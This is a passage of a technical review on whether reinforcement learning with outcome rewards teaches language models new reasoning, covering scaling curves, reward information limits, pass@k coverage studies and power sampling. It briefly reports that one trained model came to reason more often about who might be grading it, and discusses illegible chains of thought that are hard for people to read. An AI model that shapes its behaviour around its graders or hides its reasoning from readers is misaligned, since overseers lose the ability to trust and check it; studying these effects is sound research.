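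Long training can also keep improving game-playing agents without tree search. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their actor-critic method includes a predictor of future reward, which gives feedback on individual actions. They rated the agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess, by comparing scores on the same set of levels. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the agent trained with more computation would win roughly four out of five comparisons. Their largest run set a new record on Craftax.

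Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found similarly predictable gains for AlphaZero. But they found a stretch in Craftax where the best model size did not grow with computation, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

### The size of actual runs

With $N$ rollouts of $L$ tokens each and a pass rate of $p$, right-or-wrong rewards supply

$$\text{at most } N\,H(p) \text{ bits in total, or } \frac{H(p)}{L} \text{ bits per token}$$

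More rollouts raise the total number of bits that rewards provide, but at the same pass rate, longer rollouts provide fewer bits per token. A trillion tokens is enough for 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, but only 10 million of 100,000 tokens. On hard problems, longer rollouts can still provide as many bits per token if they raise the pass rate enough. For example, if ten times as many tokens raise the pass rate from 1% to 50%, each score carries about 12 times as many bits.

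A run with 100 times R1-Zero's rollouts could receive at most about 530 million bits from its rewards, or 67 megabytes. Allowing for the overlap between rollouts on the same problem reduces this to about 17 megabytes. The higher figure is about 0.04% of what the model's 660 billion weights could store at 2 bits per weight. But 67 megabytes is also nearly 70,000 times the length of the compressed mathematics update that Zhu and colleagues produced, so the limit on reward information leaves plenty of room for changes to accumulate.

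The extra rollouts would help less in finding rare patterns. If the model never changed during the run, a one-in-a-trillion pattern would still have only a 0.05% chance of appearing.

Such a run would also take a lot of computation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. Training the same model on 100 times as many rollouts of the same length would therefore take nearly four times as much computation as pretraining.

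Several research reports give enough detail to count the rollouts. They include Khatri and colleagues' longest run on a model with eight billion weights, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run after they extended it, and *SCALECUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer:

| Run | Update steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million |
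| Khatri and colleagues | 7,400 | about 2,048 | about 15 million |
| Cheng and colleagues | 350 | 8,192 | 2.9 million |
| *SCALECUA* | up to 1,000 | 256 | up to 256,000 |

The total for Khatri and colleagues is uncertain because they describe the batch as 2,048 prompts, but elsewhere say their larger batches were 2.5 times their usual 768 rollouts. In the table, 2,048 is therefore assumed to be the number of rollouts. They also describe ProRL, a run of about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a much smaller model. ProRL's developers claimed that prolonged training had uncovered strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

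Xiaomi's runs have far larger steps. Each step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts, so 212 steps would match R1-Zero's total number of rollouts. Each rollout is roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. Besides checking whether a solution passes its tests, Xiaomi uses a grader to compare the solutions within a group and distinguish better successes from worse ones. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one. For the larger model, generating rollouts took 43.8% of that cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. The larger model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training.

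A single total would be less informative for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own reinforcement learning, then merged them by on-policy distillation. Habits from different experts combine only in the merged model, which learns from teachers that score every token, so any new combination would be partly due to this denser feedback.

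Closed laboratories disclose much less. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord observed that they often treat training curves as confidential. OpenAI published charts of how its first reasoning model, o1, improved with computation, but removed the absolute amounts of computation. Most available figures are relative. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation from o1 to its successor o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computation as pretraining.

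An outsider can't calculate a bit budget from any of this, because that requires the number of rollouts and their pass rates. Wilhelm (2026) asks researchers in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* to report their total computation and how they divided it among model size, rollouts, weight updates and grading. That would make runs easier to compare, though a count of update steps would be more useful for judging accumulation.

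### How performance grows with computation

Khatri and colleagues measured how returns change over a long run. They trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, held out another 1,000, and checked the pass rate on those every 100 steps. After an early phase that they left out of the fit, it followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, close to the value for the paper's recommended method, three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 90% of the possible gain and ten times yields 99%.

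A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. The ceiling depended on the training method, and was 0.61 for the recommended recipe and lower for the established methods tested. In an earlier experiment, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches.

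Since numerical precision can move the ceiling this much, a plateau is not always a limit of the base model. A ceiling is also compatible with the accumulation argument, because the formula applies to one model and one set of training problems, whereas accumulation may require new and harder problems as training goes on. The base model still matters a lot. A larger model overtook the eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after a large amount of reinforcement learning more closely than it predicts its performance just before reinforcement learning. If long training gradually erased the base model's influence, pretraining loss should predict the later performance less closely.

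Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time the computation doubles. They fitted both to the first 200 steps, where the two were hard to tell apart, and then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the computation. In the later steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

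Cheng and colleagues also show that both rules can hold approximately when training only shifts probability towards valid strategies from a fixed list. Such reweighting would also produce a smoothly rising score, so we cannot tell from scaling curves whether a long run has produced new reasoning. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly warns that benchmark gains may reflect a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the same ceiling, or a change in what the test measures.

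### The cost of going further

Ord expects the amount of computation reinforcement learning requires to limit how far it can improve language models. OpenAI's charts for o1 plot accuracy on AIME problems against computation on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in training computation raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training slope is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training computation.

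He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one from board games, suggest that a 100-fold increase in training improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Combined with the o1 slopes, these estimates imply that reinforcement learning would have to grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next.

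The first increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used for training because reinforcement learning started so small. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining's computation increases the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further growth became too expensive. His argument depends heavily on a few published charts and one mathematics competition, and the comparison with pretraining is especially rough.

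Ord linked the poor scaling to the small amount of information in outcome rewards. A reader of the essay objected that low efficiency alone cannot make the slope shallower. Suppose performance in pretraining follows $a + b \log C$, and reinforcement learning needs $k$ times as much computation for the same effect. Its performance is then

$$a + b \log \frac{C}{k} = (a - b \log k) + b \log C$$

The curve moves to the right, but its slope is still $b$. The slope falls only if reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as training continues. The reader suggested three possible causes: scores carry less information as accuracy rises, rollouts get longer, and the model overfits to its training problems.

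Ord agreed that his explanation had the wrong shape to account for the slope, and pointed to the lengthening rollouts. R1-Zero's responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps $s$, total computation $C$ grows roughly as $s^2$, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with $\log s$, its slope against $\log C$ is then half its slope against $\log s$. The reader noted that, more generally, length that grows as $s^k$ divides the slope by $k+1$.

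This explains part of the gap with pretraining, since Ord's figures imply a slope only a third as steep. It would explain the whole gap if inference scaled as well as pretraining, though Ord warned that the calculation rested on some large assumptions. The reader guessed that the true disadvantage was a factor of 1.5 to 2 in the slope, and expected it to shrink. While reinforcement learning was cheap, developers could add computation more easily than good training problems, but as computation becomes expensive, improving the problems becomes a better investment. That would also give developers a reason to build the curricula that the accumulation argument depends on.

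*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that developers have already twice found a new way to scale and may do so again. It also estimates that better algorithms multiply effective computation by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, for a combined tenfold increase every 1.6 years. At that pace, a million-fold increase would take nearly ten years, if the gains in algorithms apply to reinforcement learning.

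Developers must also weigh longer reinforcement learning against other uses of the same computation. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified theory in which the optimal split gives pretraining the largest share, while the share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as total computation grows. Another participant in the discussion of Ord's essay argued that the best split for abilities that both methods can teach may matter little, because even if it gave reinforcement learning only 5%, developers might use most of their computation on reinforcement learning to teach skills that pretraining on natural text cannot. The participant assumed that reinforcement learning can teach such skills, which is the point in dispute.

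## Whether trained models solve problems that their base models cannot

If outcome training only reweights the base model's reasoning, the base model should solve every problem that the trained model solves, given enough attempts. New reasoning should let the trained model solve some problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. Researchers test this by having both models attempt the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

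### Measuring success over many attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts on a problem succeeds. For a problem with pass rate $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A pass rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%, and a pass rate of 0.1% gives 23%.

Researchers don't know the exact pass rate, so they sample $n$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

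$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ rollouts, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 rollouts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only failures, so pass@3 is 53%. Averaging over every set makes the estimate less noisy than drawing a single set of three. When $n$ equals $k$, there is only one set, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. The average pass@$k$ over a whole test at large $k$ is the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once.

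Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each of them 10% of the time. Its score is 10% with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and practically 100% with 256 attempts (pass@256). If training makes the model always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Under ideal reweighting, the exponential tilt raises the pass rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so the trained model's coverage should never fall below the base model's. When a base model overtakes its trained version, training must have lowered the pass rate on some problems.

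### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Their mathematics models included Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. They sampled up to 128 rollouts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

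The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The pattern was the same on programming and image problems.

Trained models and their starting models also solve mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On 51 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

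Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by about 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. This is evidence against the idea that more training on its own accumulates new reasoning. But the run had fewer than a tenth of R1-Zero's rollouts and reused a fixed set of problems, so it did not test training on increasingly hard problems, which the accumulation argument requires.

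Some trained models do score slightly higher than their base model. In a comparison of six training algorithms, Reinforce++ beat the base model's pass@256 by about half a point on all three problem sets, and all six algorithms beat it on MATH500. Each margin amounts to a few problems, which suggests that short training runs leave coverage roughly unchanged.

Another part of their argument uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over tokens. On two AIME problems, they found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same likelihood as the more probable of its own. This is weak evidence about rare strategies. Suppose the base model would start on a certain approach once in a million attempts but would assign typical probabilities to every later step. The rare choice adds 20 bits of negative log-probability. Spread over a 1,000-token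 solution, that is 0.02 bits per token, which raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Distillation, by contrast, raised coverage on these benchmarks. A Qwen2.5-Math model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$, so the benchmarks left room for coverage to rise.

### Counting problems gained and lost

Average coverage can stay level while a model learns to solve some problems and loses the ability to solve others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models problem by problem. One of their main subjects was ProRL, a long NVIDIA training run whose developers claimed it had extended a model's reasoning. Four members of Wu's team had also worked on ProRL.

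ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on R1's outputs. To keep the model exploring, ProRL modified GRPO's clipping and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues gave most models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others, but they gave OLMo-2 256 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
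|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, though some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and two identical copies of it make 8,192 attempts each, there is about a 47% chance that only one copy solves the problem. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

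The counts are less informative about whether training can help a model solve new problems, because the starting models left few unsolved. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 problems and missed 841. After training, the model failed 6.8% of the problems it had previously solved and solved 5.7% of those it had missed. For OLMo-2, a weaker model with more room to improve, both rates were about 12%. Coverage did shrink, but a ratio of nearly four losses to each gain makes new successes look rarer than they were.

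ProRL's results also varied a lot between tasks. Wu and colleagues tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved everything.
- On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model led by 40% to 30%.
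- On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest budget tested. One asks for the rule that transforms a row of digits, another for a plan to move boxes, and the third for a colouring of a 20-vertex graph.

The last group is the best evidence that prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and it is more convincing because it comes from a team that found net losses overall. Plyusov and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues as support for the view that training can expand this range.

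Supervised fine-tuning preserved coverage better than reinforcement learning in a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems, one on worked solutions and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO copy solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned copy. With 256 attempts, the DAPO copy solved 55.2%, fewer than the fine-tuned copy (66.9%) or the base model (63.2%).

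### Guesses, answer formats and memorised tests

At large $k$, a model has many chances to reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts and to more than 99.9% within 8,192. On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and the first version of ProRL solved 25, a difference that could be due to luck.

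A model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to reach the right answer by luck, although models don't guess uniformly. Wu and colleagues found that training made final answers less varied in every comparison. For ProRL, the entropy of the answers fell by about half while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Trained models may therefore lose some coverage on such tests because they make fewer lucky guesses.

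Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, came from sound reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and solved 24 of them at least once with sound reasoning. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the base model could sometimes give without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

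Most of the base model's rare successes were therefore genuine. But the check included too few AIME problems to establish how much of the base model's lead at large $k$ was genuine. The CoT-Pass@K measure would address this more directly, because it counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Wu and colleagues report that outcome training looks better under such measures.

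Guessing cannot fully explain the losses, because coverage also fell on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. On 323 LiveCodeBench problems, the first version of ProRL gained 10 and lost 21 relative to its base model.

Answer formats create the opposite bias. In Reasoning Gym, ProRL's starting model often wrote answers that the checker could not parse, such as a fraction in the wrong notation or a row of digits without spaces. ProRL had been trained on these puzzles and usually followed the required format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more answer formats, so their results are not directly comparable with ProRL's original scores. ProRL kept its lead on the three puzzles after these changes, though Wu and colleagues think better formatting may still contribute to it.

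Contaminated tests also distort the comparison, because an answer recalled from pretraining counts as a success. This raises the base model's coverage and leaves fewer new problems for training to add. Many MATH500 problems, for example, were probably in the pretraining data of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Newer problems reduce this risk. Yue and colleagues used LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and the base models still overtook the trained ones.

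### Why coverage falls, and what can raise it

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in coverage does not show that training taught nothing new. If one of eight rollouts on a problem succeeds, this suggests a pass rate of around one in eight, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. Further updates on that problem cannot add to coverage, but they can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already prefers, at the expense of rarer ones.

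The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, at least seven of the eight attempts succeeded in 64% of the training groups.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some were solved during training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. The gains need not involve new reasoning, because 256 failures show only that the pass rate is probably below about 1.2%. A rise from 0.2% to 2% would make many such problems go from unsolved to solved.

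In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, but this version gave every failure a negative score, so each update made the sampled attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks. Lowering the probability of common wrong attempts leaves more probability for other attempts, including correct solutions too rare to appear among the eight.

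This weakens Patel's argument that a pattern must appear in a successful rollout before training can strengthen it. But eight failures on a hard problem carry almost no information about what would work, so the gain probably comes from a wider search rather than a newly learned method. Chen and colleagues' full method puts most of the weight on these groups of failures and also learns from a few rare successes. On AIME 2025, it raised the number of problems solved in 256 attempts from 16 to 19 out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 14. On three larger benchmarks, it kept coverage within half a point of the base model's.

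*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves only rarely. During training, the model can settle on a common wrong approach to such a problem before it samples the rare correct one. It is unlikely to lose coverage of problems it solves easily, and it has no coverage of problems it never solves. The paper proposes a remedy that protects existing coverage, but does not claim that the remedy finds solutions the base model lacks.

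Coverage can fall even when there are no alternative solutions to lose. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes with exactly one correct route each, and pass@k could still decline. When it did, the model must have become less likely to find that route on some mazes. Low randomness doesn't fully explain the drop in coverage either. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

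Coverage can also rise during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model across 13 training checkpoints. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That interpretation is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems the model could solve before training, but it does not explain the 2.4-point gain.

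As further evidence for this interpretation, they inserted mistakes into solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's activations. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, so training did not seem to improve the model's internal representation of reasoning errors. The model could still have become better at avoiding errors, which this test does not measure.

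### Getting similar results without training

If reweighting is all that training does, a better way of sampling from the base model might replace it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results:

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

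Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a response starts with "First" 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "Let" and continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those full responses has a probability of 20%. At $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling picks "First" 16% of the time, because "Let" is the more likely first word. Power sampling picks "First" 84% of the time, because it leads to the most likely full response.

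Calculating $p_\alpha$ exactly would require the probability of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by generating part of a response, choosing a random position, and regenerating everything after it. They accept or reject the new version based on how probable each version is under the base model, then repeat. The process uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training, problem set or checker.

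For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt per problem gave these results:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered most of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and beat GRPO on programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. With many attempts per problem on MATH500, it also kept the base model's coverage (the share of problems solved at least once), while GRPO did not. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 tests.

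The base model's starting score in Karan and Du's study exaggerates the room for improvement. Chen and colleagues measured the same model at 64.5% on MATH500, using a moderate temperature and accepting a correct answer in any box in the response. Their GRPO model scored 77.5%, close to Karan and Du's, so GRPO added 13 points in their study and 29 in Karan and Du's. Sampling settings and answer formats probably account for much of the larger gain. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, beating the GRPO run that Karan and Du used for comparison means little, because that run hardly improved on the base model in mathematics and did worse in programming.

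In Zhang and colleagues' sharpening experiment, power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, whose problems are harder. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 10.0% of 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as standard sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling, but always choosing the most likely token did almost as well as power sampling. Across the AIME problems, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, partly because the text fell into repetition more often.

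The trained version of that model solved 19.3% of the same problems. Power sampling doesn't use information about which answers are correct, so it works only when the base model's most likely responses are also its best. On AIME they often are not, and training with the reward reinforces good reasoning that selecting by likelihood misses. The trained model's result is still compatible with reweighting, since standard sampling from the base model solved 30% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts.

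### When a rare solution counts as present

With unlimited attempts, a base model would solve every problem, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues concede. The claim that training doesn't enable a model to solve new problems is therefore informative only if it specifies a limit on the number of attempts.

Wu and colleagues count a problem as accessible only if its pass rate exceeds a chosen threshold. The number of samples limits how low that threshold can be. After 8,192 failures, we can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 1 in 2,700. A solution with a probability of one in a billion would need nearly 700 million attempts for an even chance of appearing, so in these experiments it would be indistinguishable from a solution with zero probability.

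When a trained model solves a new problem, training may have raised its success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which is reweighting, or from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100, which is rewriting. Both would appear as the same gain in coverage. If any solution with a probability above zero counts as present in the base model, both cases are reweighting, and no experiment could show otherwise. A practical definition therefore has to treat a one-in-a-billion solution as absent.

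Long solutions show how training can cross that gap without inventing any single step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", where the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose every step has to be right and errors are independent:

| Steps in the solution | Success if each step is 80% reliable | Success if each step is 95% reliable |
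|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 40 | 1 in 7,500 | 13% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 170 |

The model solves ten-step problems often enough to learn from outcome rewards. If training on them raises the reliability of each step from 80% to 95%, its pass@256 on 100-step problems rises from almost zero to 78%, even though it never earned a reward on a problem of that length. The paper concludes that models reach previously inaccessible solutions by improving the skills they already have.

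Whether the result counts as new depends partly on whether one looks at single steps or the complete solution. Training only made more likely the steps that the base model already did 80% of the time, but the base model would almost never have written the complete solution. The argument does not apply if the base model has no chance of getting some step right, because practice on the other steps will not help.

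Wu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for ProRL's lead on puzzles. Colouring a graph takes many small choices that must all be compatible, and a model may make most of them correctly yet rarely get a whole colouring right. Rewarding complete solutions would make the model more reliable at combining correct choices. Wu and colleagues have not tested this explanation against the simpler possibility that the model learned the answer format.

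Differences between kinds of task fit this account. Newly solved problems made up 3.6% of the second ProRL version's successes outside mathematics but only 0.7% of those in mathematics, where the starting model had already learned from R1 and solved more than nine problems in ten. More reliable steps cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and factual questions showed almost no gains. On 433 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the first version of ProRL gained 3 and lost 26.

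What the base model learned earlier also limits the gains from training, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments. Wachi and colleagues cite 2025 work by a different Zhang and colleagues that found the largest gains at the "edge of competence", on tasks that are neither trivial nor out of reach for the base model.

ProRL's new successes seem to come from that edge. Wu and colleagues measured its starting model's perplexity on solutions to OlympiadBench problems written by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. Perplexity is lower for text to which a model assigns higher probability. It averaged 1.51 for problems solved only before training, 1.65 for those solved only after, and 5.98 for those solved neither before nor after. Solutions by R1 gave the same order with smaller differences. After training, perplexity fell to 1.38 on the newly solved problems and rose to 9.55 on those that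 neither model solved. Only a handful of problems were newly solved, but their solutions were much closer to what the starting model would write than solutions to the problems that remained unsolved.

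## How far reasoning text and behaviour have moved in practice

Models trained on outcome rewards write far more text than their base models, sometimes in a style that people struggle to read. At least one also came to reason much more often about who might be grading it. These large changes seem hard to reconcile with the one-bit limit, which might lead someone to expect outcome training to change a model's reasoning slowly.

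If training only reweighted the base model's patterns, the new text should appear in the base model's samples, and rollouts that contain it should succeed more often. If the text drifted without direction from the reward, repeated runs should drift in different ways, and removing the new text should reduce accuracy only slightly. If training rewrote the model's reasoning, the new text should be missing even from a very large sample of the base model's output, and the trained model should be unable to reach its answers without it.

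### Longer responses and mixed languages

R1-Zero's average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. To see how unusual a 9,000-token response would have been at the start, suppose that the model stops after any token with a fixed probability. An average of 500 tokens then means a stopping probability of 1 in 500, and the chance of writing more than 9,000 tokens is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{9000} \approx \frac{1}{67{,}000{,}000}$$

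The run had 5.3 million rollouts, so on this assumption the early model would probably never have produced a response as long as those that later became typical. But lowering the stopping probability from 1 in 500 to 1 in 9,000 moves the distribution by only about 0.002 bits per token, or 20 bits over a whole rollout. Thousands of small updates can add up to that.

Real response lengths vary more than this, and the base model may have written a few very long responses from the start. A large sample from DeepSeek-V3-Base would show how many. The increase in checking and alternative attempts suggests that training reweighted individual steps, even if the base model would almost never have written the complete response. Some of the extra length may also be a side effect of GRPO, which penalises long failures less per token.

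R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, and later models from other developers do too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the sentence, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

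An outcome reward doesn't depend on which language the model reasons in, so drift alone could produce this mixture of languages. But DeepSeek-AI's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered R1's performance, so the mixing may have helped a little. Repeating a run with several random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations, because drift from sampling noise should produce different mixtures, while a useful habit should appear in every run.

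### Illegible chains of thought

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science problems, without the usual answer choices. The ten reasoning models were R1, R1-Zero, two Qwen models and six Claude models. The other four models included DeepSeek-V3 and two models distilled from R1. Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score how hard each chunk was to read. Ordinary prose scored 1. An organic chemistry passage that scored 5 included the words "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2".

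Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible text and then returned to normal prose for its final answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did, which suggests that reinforcement learning was the cause. Illegibility increased towards the end of a chain of thought and on harder questions. The paper's abstract reports that among models trained with the same method, larger ones tended to be less legible, but Jose's summary describes legibility as mostly unrelated to size.

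To test whether the strange text helped, Jose cut off the chains of thought of the Qwen model QwQ at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 53%. In a second test, QwQ answered every question 100 times. The correlation between legibility and correctness averaged 0.061 across questions, which would explain less than half a per cent of the variation in correctness. Jose concluded that the model made some use of the illegible text, but that the text worked no better than ordinary language. One possible explanation was vestigial reasoning, although the writer who introduced the term uses it for text that is useless to the trained model.

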